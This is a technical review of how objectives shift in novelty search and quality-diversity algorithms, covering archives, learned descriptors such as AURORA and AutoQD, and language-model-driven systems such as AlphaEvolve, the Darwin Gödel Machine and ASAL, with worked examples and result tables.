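Suppose a population has an average novelty of 4, and later scores of 3, 1, 2 and 5. Then η is 2.75/4, or about 0.69, which looks fine. But if a rise of 0.5 counts as clear, κ is 2, because 2 and 5 are both more than 0.5 above the low point of 1. η alone doesn't show that the old behaviours have become novel again.

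In the deceptive maze, neither BR-NS nor ordinary archive-based novelty search cycled. BR-NS took slightly longer to cover the maze and jumped from place to place, while the archive-based search spread outwards. On the four-legged robot task with 32-number descriptors, all three limited archives passed the η test but had high values of κ, and the larger archives did better. BR-NS had lower values on both measures. It took about 0.01 milliseconds to calculate a generation's novelty, compared with 0.042 for an archive of 6,000. However, the largest archive covered slightly more of the space, and three runs per setting are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

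### How much of the past does the search need?

In some tasks, novelty search needs only a short record of past behaviours. Lehman and Stanley limited the archive in the hard maze to 250 entries, the size of the population, with each new entry replacing the oldest. Novelty search solved the maze in all 40 runs, after 38,324 tests on average. With a permanent archive it had taken 35,109, which isn't significantly different. They suggest that the search rarely goes back to forgotten behaviours because the current population may no longer be able to produce them.

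This seems to conflict with the spiral result, where the search needed more than 1,000 entries, but the two tests had different criteria. Lehman and Stanley counted a run as successful when one robot reached the goal, whereas Salehi and colleagues wanted the search to cover the entire space. Another difference is that a genome on the spiral is a single number, so mutation can always lead back to old behaviours.

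The choice of solutions to archive matters more than how fast the archive grows. In their six-maze experiment, Gomes and colleagues ran the search with no archive, with an archive of each generation's most novel solutions, and with an archive of randomly chosen solutions, testing each at six values of k from 1 to 199. The random archive generally solved the mazes most often, explored more evenly than the novelty-based archive at every value of k, and was less sensitive to the choice of k. One possible reason is that an archive of only highly novel solutions lowers the scores of promising areas before the search has explored them. Increasing the number of solutions added per generation from 2 to 14 did not significantly change the share of runs that solved the maze.

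Keeping a record of past solutions can also harm the search. In a second experiment, Calamita and colleagues changed the score in Dominated Novelty Search by mixing in each solution's distance to a limited record of earlier solutions. The table gives the final QD-score as a percentage of the QD-score without the record.

| Task | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 98.9 | 96.0 | 66.0 |
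| Four-legged robot | 97.0 | 94.2 | 78.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 95.8 | 94.6 | 60.9 |

Giving the record more weight lowered the QD-score on every task, mainly because the algorithm covered fewer behaviours; the best fitness had little to do with it. The score probably fell because it measures the collection the algorithm holds at the end. If the algorithm has discarded a good solution, it needs a similar one to fill the gap, but the record lowers the score of any solution that resembles the lost one. The same penalty is useful in plain novelty search, which aims to reach new places.

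### The maze with two walls removed

A moving score can also keep a search going without helping it reach a goal. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search, which had nearly always solved the closed maze, solved this one in 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 2 of 100, which isn't a significant difference.

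In the closed maze, a robot eventually has to learn to avoid walls to reach a new stopping place. In the open version, it can do so by leaving the maze and driving in a slightly different direction from earlier robots. The archive lowers the scores of outside places that robots have already reached, but there is always more empty ground, so the search keeps finding novelty without learning to navigate. Searching by fitness didn't help either, because the maze still had deceptive dead ends.

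One of the six mazes Gomes and colleagues used was a similar open maze, in which 99.5% of the space the robot could reach was irrelevant to the goal. Over all six mazes, adding novelty and fitness scores with equal weight, or treating them as separate objectives, solved the task significantly more often than novelty alone. As *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* points out, a weighted sum still changes as the archive grows, but its fitness part stays fixed and continues to favour the goal. When Gomes and colleagues raised the weight of novelty from 50% to 75%, most of the advantage over pure novelty search disappeared.

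## What happens when the descriptor itself is learned?

Novelty search and MAP-Elites use the same hand-picked descriptor for a whole run, but AURORA repeatedly retrains the encoder that produces its descriptor. Two solutions that count as copies early in a run can therefore count as different later, even if neither has changed.

Grillotti and Cully give two reasons for learning the descriptor. Choosing a good one by hand takes knowledge of the robot and the task that an engineer may not have. The choice also limits what the search can find.

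### AURORA, step by step

1. Start with an empty archive, an untrained encoder and a distance threshold.
2. Pick solutions from the archive at random and mutate copies of them. (In the first round, generate random solutions instead.)
3. Run each new solution, and record its fitness and its raw sensor data, such as a camera picture.
4. Pass the sensor data through the encoder to get the descriptor.
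5. Find the nearest descriptor in the archive. If it is farther away than the threshold, the new solution enters. If it is closer, the new solution can only replace that neighbour, and only if its fitness and novelty together are better.
6. Adjust the threshold to bring the archive closer to a target size.
7. At iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, train the encoder on the sensor data of everything in the archive, then recompute every stored descriptor.
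8. Every 10 iterations, take all solutions out of the archive and try to add them again under the current descriptors and threshold. Solutions that no longer qualify are lost. Go back to step 2.

The encoder is one of two neural networks that make up an autoencoder. It compresses the sensor data, for example from 12,288 numbers to 10, and the other network reconstructs an approximation of the original data from those 10. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction closer to the original. Each round of training starts from the previous round's weights, and the gaps between rounds grow because the archive changes more slowly later in a run. Every round falls on a multiple of 10, so step 8 follows at once and the new encoder affects which old solutions stay.

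The threshold has to move because a learned descriptor has no natural unit. A distance of 1 may separate very different behaviours in one run and near-copies in another. The main version of AURORA uses a rule that Grillotti and Cully call container size control:

threshold ← threshold × (1 + K × (archive size − target size))

They set K to 0.000005. If the archive holds 12,000 solutions and the target is 10,000, the factor is 1 + 0.000005 × 2,000 = 1.01, so a threshold of 0.500 becomes 0.505 and entry gets slightly harder. With 8,000 solutions, the threshold would drop to 0.495.

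Raising the threshold removes nothing until the algorithm next re-adds its solutions. If the archive stayed at 12,000 solutions for 10 iterations, the threshold would rise by about 10%. Over 500 iterations it would rise about 145-fold, and re-adding would then remove most of the archive. Grillotti and Cully did find sharp drops in coverage when they re-added solutions only every 500 iterations.

### The loop between archive and encoder

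In an invented example, three runs of a robot each produce two numbers of sensor data, x and y. Run A produces (0, 0), B produces (4, 0) and C produces (0, 3). All three have the same fitness, the threshold is 1, and the encoder can keep only one number.

| Encoder keeps | A | B | C | Rejected as a copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 4 | 0 | C |
| y | 0 | 0 | 3 | B |

Suppose the archive holds only A and k is 1. Under the first encoder, B has a novelty score of 4 and C has 0. Under the second, B has 0 and C has 3. The ranking reverses and C's score rises, although the archive has no new entries. With a fixed descriptor and a permanent archive as the whole reference set, scores can never rise.

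The archive supplies the encoder's training data, so it influences which number the encoder keeps. Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the simplest encoders, keeps the direction in which the data vary most. If A and B are in the archive when training starts, the encoder keeps x, because A and B differ only in x. When C arrives, its descriptor is 0, the same as A's, so the archive rejects it. The next round of training still uses only A and B, so the encoder keeps x again. If A and C arrive first, the encoder keeps y and the archive rejects B.

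If all three had been in the archive when PCA was first trained, it would have kept a mixture, about 0.87x − 0.50y. A's descriptor would be 0, B's about 3.5 and C's about −1.5, so all three would stay. The same solutions under the same rules can therefore produce three different archives, depending on when each solution arrives.

The search can escape this loop. A run at (2, 3) would enter under the x encoder because of its x value and bring some variation in y into the next training. If C were fitter than A, it would replace A, and B and C differ in both numbers. Real encoders also keep more than one number and seldom drop a feature completely.

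AURORA's written rule includes the encoder's training, so it makes more sense to treat the encoder's weights as an input to that rule, like the archive, than to count each new descriptor as a new formal objective. On that reading, the switch from x to y is objective drift, and it goes further than the drift in MAP-Elites. Two solutions in a MAP-Elites grid either always compete for the same cell or never do, whereas in AURORA, A and C compete for one place under the first encoder and coexist under the second.

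### Descriptors that moved in practice

Something like the switch from x to y may have happened in a robot experiment in *Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space* (Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues, 2019). Its algorithm, TAXONS, is a form of novelty search that trains an autoencoder on pictures of the scene taken at the end of each run. In each iteration it selects either for novelty in the learned descriptor or for surprise, the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the picture. One task used a simulated four-legged robot on a floor three metres square, and success was measured by how much of the floor the robots reached.

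A version of TAXONS that selected only for novelty reached significantly less of the floor than the full algorithm. Paolo and colleagues suggest that early in the run, the autoencoder learned to reconstruct the robot's large body and ignored its legs, so the descriptor recorded where the robot stood and novelty search spread robots over the floor. In their account, the autoencoder later got better at reconstructing the legs, and novelty search began collecting robots with different leg arrangements instead of different positions. They didn't test this hypothesis separately. It fits with another result on this task, where a version that selected only for surprise did better than full TAXONS, because a body in an unusual place causes a larger reconstruction error than a leg does.

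The thesis *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) concludes that designers who let a system learn its behaviour space cannot control which information goes into that space.

TAXONS weakens the feedback between archive and encoder in two ways. It trains on all of the roughly 3,000 solutions it tested since the last training, including those that never entered the archive, so C would have been in the training data. It also never removes solutions from its archive and only recomputes their descriptors. The learned descriptor still reduced coverage compared with novelty search that used a hand-coded position as its descriptor. Averaged over 20 runs, TAXONS covered 66% of a maze versus 73% for novelty search, 42% of the floor versus 56%, and 39% versus 64% of a table on which a robot arm pushed a cube.

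Chen (2026), in *Loreley*, directly measured how much a learned descriptor changed during a run. Loreley evolves whole software repositories. Language models propose edits, and a grid of 64 cells keeps versions that differ from one another. The descriptor averages numerical summaries of a repository's files, then uses PCA to reduce the average to three coordinates. In a run on the compression library Zstandard, Loreley refitted the PCA after every eight new versions. Of the 51 versions the grid admitted during the run, 22 (43.1%) belonged in a different cell under the final PCA than under the PCA used when they were admitted. This figure covers the entire run, so it doesn't show how much a single refit changed.

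After each refit, Loreley rebuilds its grid from the versions it still holds. It never restores a version it discarded under an earlier projection, even if the new projection would put that version in an empty cell. Chen notes that the archive's contents therefore depend on when the refits happen. In a separate experiment, Loreley did no better than a method that kept editing the best version so far, but that experiment didn't vary the descriptor, so it doesn't show whether the drift did any harm.

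AURORA has the same limitation, since it re-adds only solutions that are still in its archive. One remedy would be to store the sensor data of every solution ever tested and rebuild the archive from the full history. In AURORA's maze experiment, that would mean storing 1.28 million pictures of 12,288 values each, or about 16 gigabytes at one byte per value. Storing that much data is probably feasible, but re-encoding all the pictures after every training would take time.

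### Maze, hexapod and air hockey

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs per method and 128 new solutions per iteration. One task uses a hexapod, a six-legged walking robot, and in another, air hockey, a robot arm pushes a puck.

| | Maze | Hexapod | Air hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Picture of the maze at the end (12,288 numbers) | Picture from above at the end (12,288 numbers) | 50 positions of the puck (100 numbers) |
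| Hand-coded descriptor | Robot's final position | Robot's final position | Puck's final position |
| Fitness rewards | Low energy use | Ending at the angle that a circular path would give | Low energy use |
| Iterations | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Rounds of encoder training | 44 | 54 | 13 |
| Target archive size | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The most informative comparison is with an algorithm that is identical except for its hand-coded descriptor. To compare the two, Grillotti and Cully divided the space of final positions into a 40 by 40 grid. Coverage is the share of cells that the archive fills. Grid mean fitness is the average fitness of the best solution in each filled cell.

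On all three tasks, AURORA's coverage came close to that of the hand-coded version. Its grid mean fitness was also close in the maze and with the hexapod, but significantly lower in air hockey, probably because of the sensor data. The maze picture contains little besides the robot's position, while the air hockey data describe the puck's whole path. In air hockey, AURORA's archive therefore has to hold many different paths to the same end point, which leaves fewer places for improving the best one.

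For each cell of a coarser grid, Grillotti and Cully measured how much of the table the paths ending there crossed, and AURORA's paths were significantly more diverse. With more than two numbers in its descriptor, AURORA also found a wider range of body angles for the hexapod than the hand-coded version did. In some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back, which the hand-coded descriptor did not encourage.

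AURORA didn't always match the methods with hand-coded descriptors. On the hexapod, plain novelty search with the hand-coded descriptor reached substantially more cells than every other method. Novelty search ignores fitness, though, and its solutions were much less fit.

Moving the threshold badly can destroy an archive. Besides container size control, Grillotti and Cully tested an older rule that sets the threshold after each training from the largest distance between any two descriptors:

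threshold = largest distance / (K × target size)^(1/n)

Here n is how many numbers the descriptor has, and K is 18 in air hockey. With a target of 10,000, the threshold is about 1/424 of the largest distance when n = 2. When n = 10, it is about 30%, so very few solutions can fit. The air-hockey archive shrank to almost nothing when the descriptor had more than four numbers. In the maze and with the hexapod, the older rule lost significantly more solutions than container size control did each time solutions were re-added. Grillotti and Cully think the older rule's threshold alternated between letting in too many solutions and throwing them out again. Container size control kept the archive near its target for every descriptor length they tried.

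Each re-adding is designed to remove some solutions, since one that has become a near-copy of another should go. But a later encoder might have counted a removed solution as new.

### Does any fixed score survive a new encoder?

Grillotti and Cully score archives on a hand-coded grid because the learned descriptor gives no common scale. Two runs of AURORA end with different encoders, so 80% coverage in one learned space can't be compared with 70% in another. Training also changes the encoder within a single run, so coverage before and after a round of training can't be compared either. The hand-coded grid stays fixed, but AURORA doesn't use it to guide the search, so the score on it can fall during a run.

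Coverage sometimes falls when the descriptor is learned. One version of AURORA was more likely to select parents whose sensor data the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. On the hexapod, this version's coverage dropped significantly after 5,000 iterations, possibly because the archive filled up with outliers that made the encoder worse. In noise-free MAP-Elites, by contrast, the number of filled cells can't fall.

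A score in the learned space also depends on how the encoder was trained, not only on the archive. After one maze run with a two-number descriptor, Grillotti and Cully trained a fresh encoder on the final archive. It arranged the solutions more coherently than the encoder AURORA had trained step by step. The same archive can therefore have different descriptors, so adding up distances or cells in the learned space does not give an objective that depends on the archive alone.

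Entropy is a better candidate. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, argue that AURORA indirectly maximises the entropy of the robot's full trajectories. Write s for a trajectory and b for its descriptor. Because b is computed from s,

H(s) = H(b) + H(s | b)

where H(s | b) measures the variety among trajectories that share a descriptor. H(s) can therefore never be smaller than H(b). On their account, training the encoder shrinks the gap between the two, and searching then raises H(b), which pushes up the minimum possible value of H(s). The definition of H(s) doesn't mention the encoder, so it could stay fixed while the encoder changes.

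But raising the minimum doesn't guarantee that H(s) goes up. Suppose the archive holds four runs, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 3), in equal shares, so H(s) is log 4, or 1.386. An encoder that keeps only x gives two different descriptors, so H(b) is log 2, or 0.693. When the algorithm re-adds its solutions with a threshold of 1, it drops one run from each pair with the same x, say the two runs with y = 3. If it then finds a run at (8, 0), the archive has three runs with three different descriptors. H(b) has risen to log 3, or 1.099, but H(s) has fallen from 1.386 to the same value.

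A good encoder would avoid this loss by keeping some of y. Grillotti and Cully use Fano's inequality to argue that training shrinks the gap. The inequality bounds the gap using the probability that the decoder reconstructs a trajectory incorrectly. But with continuous sensor data, a reconstruction is almost never exactly right, so the bound is loose unless you round the data coarsely. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) add that the argument assumes a discrete state space and doesn't formally connect the entropy of trajectories with the diversity of the controllers that produce them.

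The entropy argument gives a good reason to expect AURORA's archives to become more varied over a run, and the experiments mostly support this. In MAP-Elites, the QD-score is guaranteed never to fall when the archive changes, but no known fixed score has that guarantee in AURORA.

### Freezing the descriptor

The simplest way to stop this drift is to train the encoder before the run and then freeze it. Grillotti and Cully describe several such systems. In one, an encoder trained on pictures of handwritten digits supplied the descriptors for digits that robot arms drew. In another, Innovation Engines, the descriptors were the labels that an image-recognition network assigned to generated pictures. With a frozen encoder and a fixed grid, the search is ordinary MAP-Elites and keeps its archive-level objective.

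Freezing the encoder requires a suitable dataset, and it stops the drift without removing the bias. An encoder trained only on A and B and then frozen would keep treating C as a copy of A, no matter how many solutions with new values of y the search found.

A search can also use a large learned model without learning its descriptor. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses a frozen model, trained on recorded robot behaviour, that turns a list of 50 numbers into a controller. The algorithm mutates these numbers instead of the thousands of weights in a neural network. The descriptor is a hand-defined grid of 50 by 50 cells. On tasks with rare or misleading rewards, methods that mutated network weights scored close to zero, while this one found many good solutions. The gain came from searching a better space and didn't require the objective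 to change.

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model to write the descriptor. The model is prompted to identify four relevant moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and to write the code that extracts information at those moments. If the code stays the same throughout the run, this descriptor is as fixed as one that a person wrote.

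*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns its descriptor from human judgements of how similar solutions are. In the invented example, people might say whether A is more like B or more like C. If they choose B, the descriptor should give more weight to y, so that C ends up farther from A. If all the judgements come before the run, the descriptor is frozen. If people keep judging new solutions and the system keeps retraining, the descriptor drifts, and the archive again influences its own entry rule by determining which solutions people see. Unlike AURORA's descriptor, though, this one is tied to something outside the archive, because it depends on human judgements.

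### Moving only the projection

AutoQD keeps the underlying distance fixed and changes only part of the descriptor. It describes a controller by how often the controller visits each combination of state and action, with early steps counting more than late ones. At the start, it draws a large set of random cosine functions, which then stay fixed, and averages each one over a controller's runs to get a long list of numbers. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two such lists approximates a standard distance between the two controllers' patterns of visits, and that the approximation improves with more functions and more sampled runs.

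A grid can't handle so many dimensions, so AutoQD projects the list onto a few with a form of PCA that gives fitter controllers more weight. It periodically refits this projection on the archive. In the invented example, AutoQD records both x and y for every run and changes only the direction onto which it projects them. The loop remains, because a controller that the archive rejects has no influence on the next projection. But the fixed distance provides a consistent measure of the whole archive's variety at any point in the run.

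Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with a hand-coded descriptor and two versions of AURORA, one that encoded the whole trajectory and one that encoded only its last state. All four used CMA-MAE as the search algorithm. The table shows QD-scores on a hand-coded grid, in units of 10,000, averaged over three runs.

| Task | AutoQD | Hand-coded | AURORA, last state | AURORA, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
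| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 19.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

AutoQD beat the hand-coded descriptor on every task, even though the scoring grid used that descriptor. AURORA did poorly on Ant and had mixed results elsewhere. These AURORA results conflict with *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), which found that AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites. The two studies used different search algorithms, and three runs per method is a small sample. AutoQD and AURORA also use different data, so the comparison can't show that AutoQD did better because of its fixed distance.

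On Walker2d, the projection still put too much weight on the foot joints, and the search missed gaits in which the robot lifts its whole legs. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also warn that gradient-based search methods could become unstable if the descriptor keeps changing.

### Letting more parts move

One of several extensions of AURORA, by Coiffard and colleagues, aims to correct what they call initialisation bias. Early solutions are mostly poor and similar, so the encoder learns to tell them apart and later maps truly new solutions to a small region of the descriptor space. Their remedy is extinction, which deletes all solutions at regular intervals except the best one and a random 5% of the rest. The encoder's next training then depends much less on the early solutions.

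Coiffard and colleagues also trained the encoder to place solutions with similar fitness close together and solutions with different fitness farther apart, instead of reconstructing the sensor data. This could bring back deception, since Lehman and Stanley's novelty search solved the hard maze much less often when fitness itself was the descriptor. That didn't seem to happen here, probably because the encoder still receives the whole trajectory. With both changes, AURORA matched the best method with hand-coded descriptors and in some cases beat it by up to 34%.

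Janmohamed and Cully (2025), in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, extend AURORA's kind of archive to tasks with several fitness measures. Each solution competes with those within twice the distance threshold. Container size control keeps adjusting this threshold, so the solutions it competes with can change even while the encoder stays the same. On some of the five robot tasks tested, the method doubled the score of existing methods, which use a grid. Janmohamed and Cully found that a grid often worked badly in a learned space, even when they estimated the space's limits in advance.

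RUDA, another extension, adapts the descriptor space to a task. In *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022), a separate program regularly uses the archive to solve a task, such as walking to a target, and stores the solutions it used in a buffer. A new solution's relevance is 1 divided by its average distance to the nearest solutions in the buffer. RUDA multiplies the new solution's distances to solutions in the archive by this relevance before comparing them with the threshold.

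Suppose the threshold is 1 and a new solution is 0.6 from its nearest neighbour in the archive. If its average distance to the buffer is 0.5, its relevance is 2, its adjusted distance is 1.2, and it enters the archive. If its average distance is 2, its relevance is 0.5, its adjusted distance is 0.3, and it counts as a copy. The archive therefore becomes denser around useful behaviours. The archive, encoder, threshold and buffer all change during a run, but the task stays the same, so RUDA has a fixed standard that plain AURORA doesn't. Grillotti and Cully report that RUDA's archives suited the three tasks they tried.

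### A new encoder for every phase

The objective shifts the most in DeLeNoX. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) describes this 2013 system, which designs spaceships for arcade games. It alternates between two phases. In the first, 100 separate runs of novelty search produce 1,000 spaceships. In the second, a new autoencoder learns 64 features from those spaceships, which become the descriptor for the next search phase. Each search phase starts with an empty archive, so the search can find the same shape again and count it as new.

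Within a phase, this is novelty search with a fixed descriptor. The descriptor and the archive both change between phases, so the old and new scores are hard to compare. Liapis and colleagues accept the forgetting because the neural networks that draw the spaceships grow from phase to phase, which makes the search less likely to produce old shapes again.

Liapis and colleagues compared six phases of this system, which retrains its features, with six phases that kept the first set of features throughout. The first features came from simple, mostly V-shaped spaceships and detected little more than straight edges. Without retraining, the spaceships stayed much simpler, even though the networks drawing them had grown just as large. With retraining, the spaceships became more curved and then spiky. The researchers describe a positive feedback loop in which varied spaceships train better features,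 which in turn lead to more varied spaceships.

In the A, B, C example, the same loop kept a solution out. DeLeNoX probably differs because its networks keep growing, so new kinds of shape get into the training data whatever the descriptor measures. Liapis and colleagues expect retraining to help less when the way genomes turn into solutions stays simple and fixed.

Their diversity measurements have the same weakness as any score in a learned space, because every set of features they used came from the run with retraining. Most sets of spaceships, including those from the run without retraining, scored as highly diverse on features from the third and sixth phases. The feedback loop may also have limits. In the early phases, the spaceships of the next phase scored as the most diverse on each new set of features, as expected when the search is rewarded for that diversity. This pattern broke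 down in the last three phases, possibly because 64 features were too few to describe the more complicated shapes.

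## Does the objective also shift when language models propose and judge solutions?

Researchers use large language models in evolutionary search both to propose solutions and to judge them. Instead of mutating a solution at random, they put an existing program or text in the prompt, and the model writes a changed version. Models also score the results. Their weights usually stay frozen for the whole run, so unlike in AURORA, nothing is retrained.

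When a language model proposes solutions, its prompt often includes examples from the archive, so its proposals change as the archive grows. This affects which solutions the search finds, but not how selection ranks them. Random mutation also produces different offspring when the parents change, without changing the objective. The objective can shift only through the scoring or the rule that picks parents, and current systems handle these very differently.

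### A fixed test and an archive of parents

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. The user supplies a first program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function that tests a program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parent and several other earlier programs from a database.
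2. Put them in a prompt with their scores, and have a language model write an edit to the parent.
3. Apply the edit and run the evaluation function on the new program.
4. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

AlphaEvolve's evaluation function doesn't depend on what is in its database. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best method for 56 years had needed 49. The new method is better however many programs the search has stored.

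AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and from island models, in which several populations evolve separately. Novikov and colleagues describe it only in outline. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as features that keep the stored programs varied. If the database works like a MAP-Elites grid over such features, the objective drifts only in that the score needed to enter a cell can rise but not fall.

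However, the score AlphaEvolve gives a program can depend on when the program is evaluated. For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved search heuristics rather than the mathematical objects themselves. Each heuristic is a program that gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Suppose heuristic P brings any object up to a score of 80 but no further, while Q adds 5 to any object's score. From a start of 10, P reaches 80 and Q reaches 15. From a start of 80, P stays at 80 and Q reaches 85. The ranking reverses, although neither heuristic has changed and the measure of the objects is fixed.

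Something like this probably happened in the real runs. Novikov and colleagues report that the final objects often came from a sequence of heuristics, in which the early ones made large gains from simple starting points and the later ones were good at fine-tuning. These shifting scores are all based on a fixed measure, the quality of the best object so far.

In a test of whether evolution matters, the language model received the same initial program every time. It did significantly worse on two tasks, matrix multiplication and finding how many spheres can touch a central one. But this version loses all accumulated progress, so the test doesn't show whether a varied database works better than keeping only the best program.

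People also change the objective between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and reward landscapes that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Rewriting the evaluation function changes the formal objective, so it isn't drift, but it may change what the system searches for far more than the database does.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

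*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read and edit code. Each agent in the archive can modify its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on a fixed benchmark and archives it if it can still edit code. Agents are never removed from the archive.

The rule for choosing parents does change its preferences. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

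weight = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose agent a solves 50% of the tasks and agent b solves 30% and has no children.

| Working children of a | Weight of a | Weight of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.119 |

After a has its fourth working child, its weight falls below b's. If b then has a working child, b's weight drops to 0.060 and a leads again. The choice of parents can therefore drift in both directions. The benchmark score of a stays above b's throughout, and the benchmark also determines which agent counts as the best at the end.

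Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + n) a "novelty bonus", but it doesn't compare agents with one another. An exact copy of an old agent would receive the full bonus until it had children of its own.

They ran the system for 80 rounds and compared it with three reduced versions. The figures are the share of tasks that the best agent solved on subsets of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python repositories, and Polyglot contains programming tasks in several languages.

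| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| A fixed agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The initial agent solved 20.0% and 14.0%, so the version without an archive made almost no progress. It always modified its latest working agent, so one bad edit became the starting point for all later edits. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but the archive let the search build on them anyway.

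The version that always modifies the best agent comes closest to testing the drift, because its choice of parents depends only on the benchmark. But it removes both the bonus for agents with few children and the chance for weaker agents to become parents, so the 10-point gap on SWE-bench could come from either change. No version removed only the bonus. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

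Later systems allow more parts of the search to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for a clade (an agent and its descendants), so an agent's standing can change when a descendant takes the benchmark. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't edit the rule that chooses parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making modifications. A system that also rewrote its scoring rule would change its formal objective during the run, which goes beyond drift.

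### Distance in a frozen embedding

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAL, which searches for interesting simulations of artificial life, such as flocks of simulated birds or patterns on a grid of cells. ASAL turns images of each simulation into lists of numbers with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet, which gives similar lists to images with similar content. CLIP has the same role as AURORA's encoder, but it isn't retrained during the search, so the distance between two images never changes.

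The simplest of ASAL's three search methods looks for a simulation that matches a written description, such as "a caterpillar", and its scoring rule stays fixed throughout the search.

ASAL's next method looks for simulations that keep producing something new. It compares each image with the most similar earlier image from the same simulation and averages the results over time. This is a novelty score, but it doesn't depend on what else the search has found, because each simulation is compared only with its own past. Kumar and colleagues could therefore rank all 262,144 rules in one family of cellular automata, with Conway's Game of Life in the top 5%. Novelty search wouldn't give a single ranking, because a rule's score would depend on which rules came before it.

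The last way, called illumination, looks for a varied set of simulations. It scores a set by the average similarity between each member and its nearest neighbour in the set, and lower is better. Suppose the set holds a, b and c, and the similarities are 0.6 between a and b, 0.2 between a and c, and 0.3 between b and c. The most distinctive member is c, with a nearest similarity of 0.3, and the average is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. The search then finds d, which has a similarity of 0.9 to c and 0.2 to the others. If only three can stay, the best set is a, b and d, with an average of 0.467. The search therefore discards c, which had been the most distinctive member, even though the score of any given set has not changed. The designers defined the objective over the whole archive from the start, and individual scores drift as a result.

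Kumar and colleagues didn't test ASAL without the novelty comparison, though they showed some randomly sampled simulations next to the illuminated ones. Their ablation replaced the CLIP embedding. They judged by eye that the results were slightly less varied with DINOv2, another image model, and much worse with raw pixels. In preliminary tests, comparing each image with its nearest neighbour worked better than measuring the overall variance, but they give no figures.

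ASAL++, an extension of ASAL described in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), also changes the target. In each iteration, a second model proposes a new target, and ASAL then searches for a simulation that fits it. The ranking of simulations is fixed within an iteration but can change completely in the next. As with AURORA's training schedule, this counts as objective drift if the written rule includes the instruction to ask for new targets.

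### A judge that sees only the candidate

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses MAP-Elites to evolve short texts, with language models both writing and judging them. In one task, the texts are stories about a spy and a politician. The judging model is asked whether a story is good and on topic, and the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" determine the story's quality score. Its answers to similar questions, such as whether the story is a romance or a horror story, determine the story's cell in the grid.

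The judge's prompt doesn't include the archive, so the standard for comparing two stories in the same cell stays the same throughout the run, as in ordinary MAP-Elites. The judge can still be inconsistent. When GPT-4 rated the same poem several times on a scale from 1 to 10, its ratings differed by at most one point, so a poem could become an elite because of a lucky rating.

Bradley and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives over five runs each. Their method's QD-scores, as measured by the model, were significantly higher on every story and opinion task. They also had people rate a sample of the texts.

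| Method | QD-score from human ratings | Average human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with quality and diversity scores | 0.772 | 3.900 |
| Same hand-picked examples in every prompt | 0.767 | 4.133 |
| Keep only the 100 best texts, ignoring diversity | 0.650 | 3.533 |
| Keep every text, no scoring | 0.606 | 3.300 |

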